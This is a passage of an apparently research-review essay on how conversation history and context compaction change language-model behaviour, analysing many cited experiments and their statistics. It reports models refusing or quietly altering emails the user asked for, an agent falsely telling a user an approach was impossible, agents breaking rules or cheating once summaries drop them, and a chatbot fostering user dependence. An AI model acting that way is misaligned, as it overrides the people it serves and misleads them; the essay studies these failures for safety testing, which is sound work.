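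Among conversations scored as right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6% of these conversations, is the better measure of the edit's effect, because about as many conversations should move in each direction if the edit did nothing and outcomes changed only by chance. The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them exaggerates the benefit.

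### Why failures improve when nothing has changed

To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full problem. They replaced each earlier reply, one at a time, with "Acknowledged" and had the model redo everything after it, which gave 1,440 usable edits. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the score. For tasks scored as right or wrong, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

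These percentages are easy to misread because each conversation had about six edits and counted as improved if any one of them led to a better score. If each rerun independently had a 15% chance of scoring better by luck, 62% of conversations would improve at least once in six tries (1 − 0.85⁶). On average, only 31.5% of the edited positions led to a better score, while 57.6% led to no change and 10.8% to a worse one.

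Choosing only failures creates another problem, called regression to the mean. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem 60% of the time, whatever the conversation contains. You run 100 such problems, keep the 40 failures, delete a turn from each and run them again. The first runs failed by chance, so about 24 will now succeed even though the deletion had no effect.

The remedy is to take the same failures and have the model redo the same turns without any edits, as a baseline. Li and colleagues did this for 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations, with 219 edits. The edits raised the score by .085 on average compared with the unedited replays (confidence interval .027 to .154). Of the edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference.

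The average gain over all 237 conversations, measured without this control, was .148. The two samples differ, so the gap between the figures doesn't isolate the effect of luck. Still, running only the edits on those 40 conversations wouldn't have shown how much of the gain came from the edits.

In the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by .358 compared with redoing only the last reply. That is 13 times the gain of .027 across all conversations. Selecting failures matters here too, because redoing the last reply removes bad luck in that reply but keeps the earlier ones, which may also have been an unlucky draw. The experiment shows that those particular replies did a lot of harm, much more than a typical set does.

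In the studies of drift, the most recent text predicted behaviour best, but here an edit's effect was almost unrelated to its distance from the end of the conversation (a correlation of −.005). A summary that keeps the last few turns word for word could therefore still lose a reply that matters. Li and colleagues also looked for traces of the influential replies in Qwen3-14B's activations. Edits that helped tended to change the later activations more than edits that had no effect, but no single measure worked for every kind of task.

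### How much replays vary

Li and colleagues also tested whether their results would repeat. From each of 60 conversations, they took the edit with the largest effect and ran it twice more at a temperature of zero. For 43 of the 60 edits (71.7%), all three runs gave the same result, whether the edit helped, hurt or made no difference. Among pairs of runs of the same edit, 81.1% matched.

These edits had the largest effects the first time, so luck probably contributed to some of those effects, and an average edit may be more stable. But testers also tend to pick out striking results. If a turn seems to flip a model from safe to unsafe, there is a fair chance that it won't happen again.

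Testers can also use these figures to estimate roughly how large a real effect must be for them to detect it. Suppose 19% of paired runs differ by chance, equally often in each direction. If a tester compares one run with the full history and one with a summary in each of 60 conversations, the standard error of the difference is √(0.19/60), or 5.6 percentage points, so a true effect of five points could not be reliably distinguished from chance. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect the same effect.

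### Agents that copy themselves

An agent's history consists largely of its own actions, which gives it a lot to imitate. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in eight environments, including mazes, web shops and text games. In the same state, an agent given a long history was more likely to continue its old pattern than one given only recent steps. They call this *conversational inertia*. The models' attention to their own earlier replies also increased as the history grew, and was often on words at the matching position in those replies.

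Qwen3-8B's average score on games was 54.4 with its whole history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It was 68.9 when the software periodically deleted everything except the latest round, and 68.8 when the software also added summaries of the deleted text. Wan and colleagues conclude that summarizing helps agents largely because it removes the old text, and that the summary's content matters less. If so, an agent could behave differently after compaction even when the summary leaves out nothing important. However, these results come from small models playing games, and a summary matters more when the deleted text contains a rule such as "Ask before deleting anything".

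### What fixed user messages leave out

In an edited replay, the user's messages stay the same whatever the model now says. The comparison is clean because only the model's side differs, but it leaves out the user's reaction, which is one of the main ways a reply affects the rest of a conversation. For example, if the model had asked a good question at turn 2, the user might have supplied the missing fact at turn 3. Li and colleagues state that their estimates exclude such effects.

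In safety tests, the user's reaction may matter most. A user who gets a refusal may give up, rephrase the request or invent an excuse, while one who gets a partial answer asks for the next step. If a tester replaces a partial answer with a refusal but keeps the next message, "Great, now the second part", the user seems to have missed the refusal. The replay then measures how the model handles a conversation that would never have happened.

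Models can notice such oddities. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that GPT-5.2, after receiving a history filled with unrelated text, remarked in one reply that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised. A model that reacts to the editing itself may become more cautious or more confused, and researchers could mistake either change for an effect of the missing history.

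The tester could instead let a simulated user respond to the edited reply. This shows what would happen in practice, including how the user reacts, but the two conversations soon differ in many ways, and the tester can no longer tell whether the model's earlier words or the user's new ones caused the result. Keeping the user's messages fixed isolates the direct influence of the model's own words.

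### From task scores to safety

Li and colleagues warn, with good reason, that their results aren't direct evidence about safety. The largest drops come from tasks in which the model lacks a fact it needs and guesses. A request for help with a crime may be clear from the first message, in which case the model doesn't have to guess and this cause of failure is absent.

The effect could also differ in direction. If a model tends to stick to its earlier replies, an early refusal should make it safer and an early concession should make it less safe. Erasing the model's replies improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, so the task results can't be used to predict which would happen with a particular rule.

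Averages can also miss changes in rare events. Suppose a full history raises the share of dangerous replies from 0.1% to 1%. A judge comparing quality over 2,000 replies would see about 18 more dangerous ones. That is far too few to shift the overall result, so the judge would rate the two contexts equal. A product with a million such conversations a day would produce 9,000 more dangerous replies every day.

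## Tests of whether behaviour returns when the cause is removed

A tester can stop whatever was influencing the model and see whether its behaviour goes back to normal. Unlike an edited replay, this test leaves the conversation unchanged. It needs a positive control, a system deliberately built with a memory, to check that the measurement can detect that memory. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* describes a system that can serve as this control.

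### An agent with a built-in mood

In this experiment, software outside a 7-billion-parameter model stored the agent's "mood". Its main part was valence, a number that was negative for hostile moods and positive for friendly ones. After each turn, a program estimated the mood of the latest exchange from its words. The software then updated the stored mood and described it to the model in the next prompt. The user's messages followed a fixed 25-turn script that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14.

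Let *a* be the stored mood, *m* the estimate from the latest exchange and *u* the change in mood per turn. The update rule is

*u*ₙₑₓₜ = *μu* + (1 − *μ*)(*m* − *a*)

*a*ₙₑₓₜ = *a* + *u*ₙₑₓₜ

When *μ* is 0, the stored mood is the last estimate. When *μ* is close to 1, the mood keeps moving in its old direction for many turns.

To get the hysteresis area, the study cuts the valence curve at its lowest point, fits the recovery onto the same time points as the descent, and adds up the differences:

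*H* = Σ [*v*(recovery) − *v*(descent)]

| Stored mood | Hysteresis area | Runs in which valence became positive again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| *μ* = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| *μ* = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| *μ* = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The area grows with the persistence that the researcher built in, as it should in a positive control. But the zero in the first row holds "by construction" rather than being measured, and the formula can give a nonzero area for an agent without memory. If such an agent copies the user's tone, its valence might be 0, −1 and −2 as the user turns hostile, then −2, 1 and 2 as the user makes up. The recovery values add up to 1 and the descent values to −3, so the area is 4.

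This may be why the area is already 4.36 at *μ* = 0, where the software keeps almost nothing. The increase to 21.19 reflects momentum, since the script stayed the same. But some of it may just be slowness, because the mood of the agent with the most momentum was still bad when the script ended.

The trouble is that this area compares moments in time, and the user behaves differently on the way down and on the way up. *CrystalMem* (2026) instead computes an area over the thing the experimenter controls. It shrinks an agent's memory store to a quarter of its size, restores it, and measures the agent's performance at each size. For user pressure, the same calculation might look like this, with invented violation rates:

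| Pressure level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Falling | 10% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Gap (points) | 9 | 13 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

The area between the two curves, counting the end levels at half weight, is 4.5 + 13 + 20 + 15 + 0 = 52.5. Dividing by the four steps gives an average gap of about 13 points at equal pressure. An agent that retraces its path scores zero, but an agent whose curves cross can also score zero, because the two parts of the loop cancel. A tester should therefore report the curves as well as the area.

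Neither experiment is evidence about ordinary chat. Once there is a stored mood, the mood study measures the stored number instead of the model's replies. That number persists because its equation makes it persist, and a normal chatbot has no such variable.

### Taking a claim back

In a real chat, the text that influenced a model usually stays in the conversation after the influence ends. *Reset Is Not Recovery* tests how much this matters in seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two quizzes. On each question, the user argued for the same wrong answer in three increasingly confident messages, from "I think the answer might be" to "The correct answer is definitely". The user then asked the model to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge.

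The outcome is the probability the model gives to that wrong answer, minus the probability it gives when nobody has mentioned an answer. These are averages over the 14 combinations of model and quiz:

| History before the final question | Excess probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Three messages of pressure | 0.303 |
| Neutral conversation of the same length | −0.007 |
| "Some people mention" the wrong answer | 0.165 |
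| The wrong answer, described as unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| An earlier user's claim, quoted with a warning that it isn't evidence | 0.046 |

The neutral conversation rules out length as the cause. The average combines very different results from the two quizzes. On the harder one, MMLU-Pro, every model kept an excess of at least 0.18. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, four of the seven models stayed within 0.06 of their baseline. A model that doesn't know the answer has more reason to rely on the user's suggestion, but not after the user has withdrawn it.

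By the study's strict standard, asking the model to ignore the pressure restored normal behaviour in 2 of the 14 combinations, and an explicit retraction also restored it in 2. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, but this was guaranteed, because deletion makes the prompt identical to the baseline prompt. A neutral summary restored it in 11. However, that summary mentions only that the conversation covered "some answer options" and leaves out which one the user wanted, so it is closer to a deletion than to a faithful record and is weak evidence that summaries work.

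The study also removed the pressure one message at a time in five combinations with large effects. The excess fell from 0.462 with all three messages to 0.408 without the strongest, 0.278 without the two strongest, and 0.001 with none. The mildest suggestion and the model's reply to it were enough for 60% of the effect, and two more rounds of insistence added the rest, so the user doesn't seem to have slowly worn the model down.

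The quoted claim in the last row of the table is the closest condition here to a summary that keeps the relevant fact, and it produced only about 15% of the full effect. The effect may be small because a description influences the model less than the real exchange does. It may also be small because the quoted claim comes with a warning and omits the user's repeated insistence and the model's own answers, which may have agreed with the user. A fair comparison would need a sentence such as "The user argued for B three times, you chose B, and the user then withdrew the claim."

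*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) describes a similar partial return. Traumatic stories raised the "anxiety" that GPT-4 reported, and mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to the starting level. A complete return would have been surprising if the stories were still in the context.

### A stance that outlasts its prompt

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) studies a behaviour more closely related to safety. (This is not the Chen who studied rules lost in compaction.) *Relational positioning* is the place a chatbot gives itself in the user's life. A reply scores 0 if it steers the user towards friends, family or professional help, and 6 if it presents the chatbot as the only one who understands. Warmth doesn't raise the score, so "I'm here for you, and so is your sister" scores low.

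The main experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt and several turns of conversation establish one of two stances, encouraging dependence or keeping boundaries.
2. A generic system prompt replaces the first one, and the conversation stays.
3. Both conversations continue with identical neutral turns, the washout.
4. The tester copies the conversation, adds a neutral probe to the copy, scores the reply and throws the copy away.

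Chen found no lasting effect in short conversations. A single assertion moved the model, but the effect shrank by about 80% per turn. In conversations of up to 36 turns, the dependent and boundary-keeping stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index after the original prompt was removed. The dependent stance kept 90–96% of its initial shift, and the boundary-keeping stance kept 63–77%. The effect reached its full size within about six turns and didn't grow with longer histories.

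The three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, were all small. The scoring is also less reliable than a 60-point gap suggests. Human raters agreed well on extreme replies, with an α of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but α was about 0 on ordinary replies in the middle of the scale. Showing AI judges the whole conversation didn't make them agree more. Chen therefore relies only on contrasts between the extremes, scores of at most 1 or at least 5 out of 6. If the 100-point index maps evenly onto that scale, a low and a high average within those ranges would be at least 67 points apart, so a 60-point gap means at least one average falls outside them. The direction of the difference is probably right, but the scoring is too unreliable to establish its exact size.

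The stance can form without an artificial prompt. Chen used only a generic prompt and started from an existing conversation in which the chatbot already encouraged dependence. After the neutral turns, 93% of the stance remained. Conversations with human supporters didn't produce this result, because the supporters kept referring the person to others and no dependent stance formed.

### Did anyone lower the pressure?

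Chen's paper seems to contradict itself on whether it tested for hysteresis. The section on short conversations describes a preregistered test, "driving the relational mode up then down", that found a single equilibrium on both models. But the limitations section withdraws any claim of two stable states because "the down-sweep hysteresis test was not run".

The limitation may refer to long conversations, where the experiments did not lower pressure in steps, or it may mean that the short test only raised pressure. The wording fits either reading. In both passages, the preregistered criterion gave a null result, and Chen also retracts an earlier positive finding based on a side measure chosen afterwards.

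An upward sweep alone can't rule out hysteresis, so the paper's evidence against hysteresis in short conversations depends on a downward sweep that may not exist. The paper contains no evidence of hysteresis in conversations of any length. The persistence results don't depend on the downward sweep because they come from a different procedure, in which the prompt is removed and neutral turns follow.

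### Accumulated evidence or path dependence

Path dependence requires two routes to the same end point, so persistence alone doesn't show it. Chen's two conversations don't share an end point in any useful sense, because in one the chatbot tells the user that nobody else understands, and in the other it suggests calling a sister. A model that reads its own earlier replies and continues in the same manner will behave differently in the two conversations.

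The stance survived when Chen shuffled the turns that had established it. This suggests that the model responds to the content of the turns rather than their order, as one would expect if it were accumulating evidence, which a summary can report. Persistence figures from one protocol also fit this explanation, because the stance was less durable than facts about the user, which any decent summary would include. After the washout, 46% of the effect of the stance remained, compared with 58% for topic preferences and 78% for facts about the user.

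I'd put less weight on the shuffling on its own, because the six shuffled turns are similar and all push in the same direction. A more informative test would combine six turns that encourage dependence with six that discourage it, and compare the results when each set comes first. Order does matter in some conversations. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that shuffling the earlier scenes of a jailbreak made models comply less.

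Chen calls the stance an integrator, although an integrator would keep growing with every turn and this effect stops growing after about six. Chen bases the label on another test, in which a few turns pushed the model away from its established stance. The model hardly moved back while those turns stayed in the context, but it returned to its earlier level when Chen removed them. That return was close to inevitable, because the model's weights were fixed and it was reading almost the same text as before the push. The lack of recovery with the turns left in is more informative, because it means that neutral turns alone didn't undo the change.

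Chen objects that text remaining in the context can't explain all this, because a single assertion also remains there but loses most of its effect each turn. The objection is fair, although several turns of consistent behaviour are much stronger evidence than one assertion. The assertion's loss of effect is also a reason to doubt summaries. A one-sentence summary of the stance might have the same effect as the full history on the first reply, then lose that effect over the next few turns, as the assertion did.

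Chen did not test a condition in which a summary replaced the history, so it is unknown whether a summary would reproduce the stance. The result would depend on what the summary mentioned. A summary containing the sentence "The assistant has repeatedly told the user that nobody else understands them" might well reproduce it, while a list of topics and pending tasks probably wouldn't.

### Taking away the persona

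Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, removed a system prompt from a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, after a fault had already removed one. An agent called Paul, which chatted with its user on Discord, began to speak of Paul as somebody else. This happened just after a series of automated check-ins, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetition had made the agent lose its persona.

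Replaying the incident word for word with the persona prompt in place produced no failures, and neither did any of the other early tests, 46 in all. The actual cause was missing from the transcript. The software sent the persona prompt only on the first turn of a session, and later turns kept the conversation but lost the prompt. Further experiments varied the prompt and the history separately:

| Persona prompt | History before the user's message | Agent treats Paul as somebody else |
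|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 automated check-ins | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | One automated check-in | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 automated check-ins | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | A full exchange with a person, in character | 0 of 20 |

The last row agrees with Chen's finding that a stance can persist in a conversation after its prompt is removed. The second row shows that this depends on what the conversation contains, since a single check-in gave the model little of Paul's persona to continue. Restoring the prompt brought the persona back in all ten sessions tested, and in all five where the prompt was removed and restored within the same conversation.

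Contradicting the agent, as the original user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose prompt had never gone missing. A tester who relied only on ordinary conversation would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour had fully returned.

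Different kinds of content also fade at different speeds. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) finds that personas assigned by a prompt weaken as a dialogue gets longer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted several kinds of content and checked for their influence over ten turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs showing a planted persona fell from 90% to 10%, while planted preferences and instructions still worked in every run. Planted false facts had no effect on that model by the end, but two Qwen models kept repeating them. These figures are rough because each condition had ten runs, and an instruction that is still in the prompt should keep working anyway. Still, a washout period long enough for a persona to fade could be far too short for a preference.

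### When the user changes direction

In the experiments so far, the tester removes an influence, whereas in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) the user reverses course. Yang calls it *relational schema lock-in* when an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's permission.

Each model first spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive either defended the decision throughout, defended it with some doubts, or came to regret it. Then came an instruction that went against the conversation. An executive who had defended the removal asked for an email offering Alex the job back, and one who had regretted it asked for an announcement that closed the door on Alex. The models wrote their own replies throughout, so they had helped to build the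 history. Each had 15 runs with each version:

| Model | Wrote the requested text | Of those, made changes nobody had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 |

Claude usually withheld the email and asked for an explanation, while Kimi mostly refused outright. DeepSeek almost always wrote what the user asked for, but tended to add apologies or self-blame to the letters inviting Alex back. When Yang asked for the models' opinions afterwards, 268 of 270 replies took a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 took such a position every time, yet had still written what the user wanted. Asking only for opinions would have missed nearly all of the difference between the models.

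In new sessions with no history, the five models Yang could still access (all but Gemini) wrote the text in all 130 attempts. The ten rounds therefore had a large effect, at least on Claude, Kimi and GLM. Yang attributes this effect to the conflict between the history and the instruction, but the baseline removes the whole conversation along with the conflict. Ten rounds of discussing a hard decision might make a model act like an adviser whatever the user asks for next. Yang could have checked this by following the same history with an instruction that agreed with it.

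This test had no summary condition either, and it looks like a summary could reproduce this effect. Of the 49 replies that held the text back without refusing outright, 44 cited things the user had said or committed to. A summary such as "The user has defended removing Alex for ten rounds and now wants to rehire him" contains the same contradiction. A model's stated reason may not be what drove its behaviour, but it's sensible to put that reason in the summary first.

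A second scenario led to a subtler failure. After a long discussion about taking a company public, the founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained an email that stated this decision. The model withheld the email in 45 replies, and in the other 36 it wrote one that changed the decision to a pause or a delay. This request wasn't among the 130 baseline requests, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the conversation history.

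Yang then tested whether users would notice such a change, in a study of 360 people with assistant replies written in advance. The participants managed an imaginary investment, decided to withdraw from it and asked for a cancellation letter. Sixty of them received a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. They rated the assistant as no more likely to question their decision than people who received a proper cancellation letter did. Some may have been content with a suspension, since 26 of the 60 people who received a proper cancellation letter said at the end that they preferred a suspension. But 11 of the 45 still said they wanted to cancel.

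## Experiments that replace the history with a summary

Researchers studying coding and office agents have replaced histories with summaries, mostly to test whether a rule stated early in a session still affects the agent afterwards.

### A forbidden request before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* comes closest to a direct test. Chen sent seven models the same request after a full history and after a summary of it. Each history began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless tasks. The model could fulfil the request only by breaking the rule. The request contained all the information the model needed, so a refusal couldn't come from missing details. A program checked the model's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

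Nine tasks, run three times on each model, gave 189 runs per condition:

| What the model received before the request | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| History in which nobody stated a rule | 47% |
| Full history with the rule | 0% |
| Summary of that history | 30% |
| Summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

For five of the models, an AI judge also checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. The 38% includes runs in which Chen planted text meant to get the rule deleted. However, when three other judges rescored 81 compaction runs, the results were similar (0% of 18 and 40% of 63).

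Compaction raised violations mainly for rules that a model could know only from its context. For five arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, the violation rate rose from 0% to 50%. For four rules that models tend to follow anyway, it rose by an average of 6 points. No model disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off a security log, with or without the rule in its context. Models seem to have learned those refusals in training, so a tester who tried only obviously dangerous requests would have found almost no effect.

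Where the rule is stored also matters. In a separate test with three models, compaction had no effect when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact. When the same rule was given as a user instruction, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 points.

### Putting the rule back

In the GLM-5.1 comparison described earlier, violations fell from 60% to 0% when Chen added only the rule to the same summary. Other differences between summaries that keep a rule and summaries that lose it, such as easier tasks or more careful models, can't explain this drop. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule every time in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations.

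The last row of the table extends this check to all seven models. The software stores the rule separately and reinserts it after every compaction. Chen presents this as a defence, but it is also a restored summary. There were no violations in 189 runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate is probably below 2%.

These checks show that the missing rule caused the violations in this experiment. They are much weaker evidence about whether a long conversation has other effects. The agents never broke a rule with the full history, so restoring the rule to the summary couldn't have made them any safer than that. The histories were also short and harmless. Nobody argued with the agent, praised it for cutting corners or got it to waive the rule once before. If such experiences weaken a model's compliance, this experiment could not have detected it.

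### Whose summary and whose behaviour

These are the full results of Chen's test, mentioned earlier, in which three models wrote summaries for one another. Each cell gives the violation rate over 15 runs with the five company policies:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

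Both the summarizer and the agent affect how often the rule is broken, although Chen attributes the failure to the summarizer alone. The summarizer's effect is well supported, since the average violation rate was 9% with GLM's summaries and over 50% with those from the other two summarizers. But the agents also differed when given DeepSeek's summaries: DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in 5 of 15. When a summary omits the rule, the agent follows its default behaviour, and some models are more likely than others to email a contract to a stranger.

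A model that follows a rule after compaction in one product may break it in another. GLM-5.1 had no violations after compaction in the main experiment, where it wrote its own summaries. With LangMem, a ready-made memory tool, it broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

### Rules vanish while scores hold steady

Chen's sessions were built for the test. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked for hours on hard tasks, such as reproducing the results of a research paper or rebuilding a program without seeing its source code. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest.

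This made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with frequent compaction on the research papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Salle and colleagues explain the stable scores by noting that the agent's work is saved in files, which it can reopen after compaction to see what it has done.

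A rule in the first message has no such backup. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary instruction explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

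The rise probably overstates how much any one model's summaries get worse, because the averages for later summaries, such as the tenth, come mostly from models that omit more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and compacted about five times per run at the lowest setting, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 and compacted about 28 times. Still, the loss is large from the start, since both OpenAI models omitted more than one rule on average in their first summaries.

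Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements for features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on scope, such as "don't touch X". A second judge from another company found more losses overall (24.5%) but a similar pattern. Summaries written to help an agent finish a job seem to preserve the description of the job better than the restrictions on the agent.

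### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

Salle and colleagues looked for, but did not find, clear evidence that agents cheated because the rules had disappeared. They state in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out compaction as the cause. Their breakdown by model supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6, where agents broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of the 12 runs with violations. The same was true of 1 of 11 such runs for GPT-5.4 and 0 of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

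Most of the OpenAI models' first violations followed a summary that had omitted the relevant rule. But these models' summaries omitted most rules nearly every time, so violations would often follow such summaries by coincidence. A better comparison covers the 60 runs without an early violation. After 1,309 summaries that left out the ban on internet access, agents broke it 23 times before the next compaction (1.8%). After 351 summaries that kept the ban, they broke it 3 times (0.9%). No agent in these runs broke either of the other rules. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 lost constraints that became relevant again, and 26 of 137 preserved ones. Violations were more common in both comparisons when the rule had been lost, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

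These results don't contradict Chen's. In *Governance Decay*, the next request could be fulfilled only by breaking the rule. An agent rebuilding a program can work for hours without needing the internet, so dropping the internet ban from its summary may never affect its behaviour. The size of a residual history effect therefore depends heavily on the probe, and losing a rule can matter much more when someone requests what it forbids than during ordinary work.

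Comparing runs by how often they compacted is less informative. When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, scores fell as compactions increased, from 0.03 below the task's average with none to 0.28 below with 32 or more, but longer runs also give agents more chances to cheat. Such comparisons can be misleading. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents succeeded in 41.1% of runs with compaction and 23.4% of runs without, largely because agents that give up early stop before they compact.

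*SkillHorizon* also found that when agents needed an earlier result, their work passed the first check 84.5% of the time if the result was still in the context and 77.2% of the time if compaction had removed it. After further attempts the gap shrank to 2 points, though the agents that had lost the result needed twice as many extra checks. Retrying can't undo some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

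### Why survival rates range from 17% to 91%

Estimates of how many constraints survive a single summary differ enormously:

| Study | What the summary covered | What had to survive | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | An invented 88-turn chat of about 23,000 characters | 20 project decisions | 91% |
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 269 user constraints | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues | At least 160,000 tokens of agent work | 3 rules against cheating | 69% |
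| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 to 220,000 tokens | One instruction about how to behave | 17% |

The top figure comes from *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) and the bottom one from Wang and colleagues. Zahn and Chana's first summary was about a ninth as long as the text it covered. Wang and colleagues compressed much more heavily, shrinking their 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average.

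The 17% is also an average over eight ways of shortening a history, two of which don't produce summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, so both lost nearly every instruction. Without these two, the average is 23%, and for GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the group, it is 50%.

Where the information appeared in the conversation explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. Wang and colleagues put the instruction in the first message, while Zahn and Chana spread their decisions throughout the chat. With one summarizer and one set of agent records, the instruction survived compaction 36% of the time when it was in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction.

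The instructions also differed in content. A summary of a software project would naturally mention "Use Python 3.11, not 3.12" because it describes the product. "Before you answer, restate my question" is about the assistant's conduct, which is also what summaries of the real coding sessions tended to lose.

Zahn and Chana then summarized the summary. After two rounds 62% of the decisions were left, and after three rounds 46%. If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have survived three. But the text also became more compressed each time, reaching a factor of 31 by the third round, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of repetition and compression. The researchers would have needed a single summary at the final length to do that. When a decision was lost, the model went back to a common default, such as three retries where the team had chosen seven, without saying it was unsure.

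Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. A safety test that compacts only once may therefore underestimate violations in a session that compacts ten times.

### Decisions that exist only in the reasoning

Some facts never reach the summarizer. Salle and colleagues tested the effect of this by deleting the model's older reasoning before it wrote each summary. GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. The scores are rough because there were only three papers and two runs of each. GPT-5.4's score also fell to 0.43 when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote its summaries. Both changes probably made the summaries less useful.

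*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes one such loss in detail. A coding agent running Qwen3.8-27B had worked out how to fix a problem with copied text, but had stated the decision only in its reasoning. After compaction, which came before it had built anything, the agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. Without compaction, the agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs. They then ran 35 sessions with each of three compaction methods. One was the product's default summary, which is written without access to the agent's reasoning. Another, which they designed, keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word. With it, the agent stuck to its plan about twice as often as with the default summary.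 The advantage remained when the agent couldn't look up its old reasoning, so what it had written and done after the decision seems to have been enough to reveal the plan.

The lost decision would fit in one sentence, so a summary might be able to capture this effect. None of the five experiments added that sentence to the default summary, so it is unknown whether it would have been enough. The evidence also comes from a single session, which the researchers picked because compaction had derailed it.

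### What is left after restoring the facts

A summary can fail because it omits a fact. If a tester restores every relevant fact and a difference in behaviour remains, the failure has another cause. There is strong evidence that omissions cause failures. Restoring the omitted rule eliminated every violation in Chen's experiment and more than halved the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions in the email experiment by Wang and colleagues.

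There is some evidence of a remaining difference too, and much of it points to the full history as the riskier condition. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues let an agent write freely or use tools after a request that would tempt it to ignore an instruction:

| Context before the request | Replies that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full history, instruction in the first message | 73.4% |
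| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, instruction added just before the request | 99.7% |

Compared with its behaviour under the full history, this agent would look much less safe in a test with the ordinary summary and safer in one with the restored summary. The residual history effect on violations is about −42 points with the ordinary summary and +26 with the restored one. These figures exclude replies the judge found unclear, but the gap between the full history and the restored summary stays above 20 points however those replies are counted.

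The 26-point difference may come mostly from the position of the instruction, not from the long conversation itself. In the full history, the instruction came about 100,000 tokens before the request, while in the restored summary it came immediately before. Wang and colleagues didn't test the full history with the instruction repeated at the end. If that also brought compliance close to 100%, the instruction's position would explain the difference without any further effect of the history.

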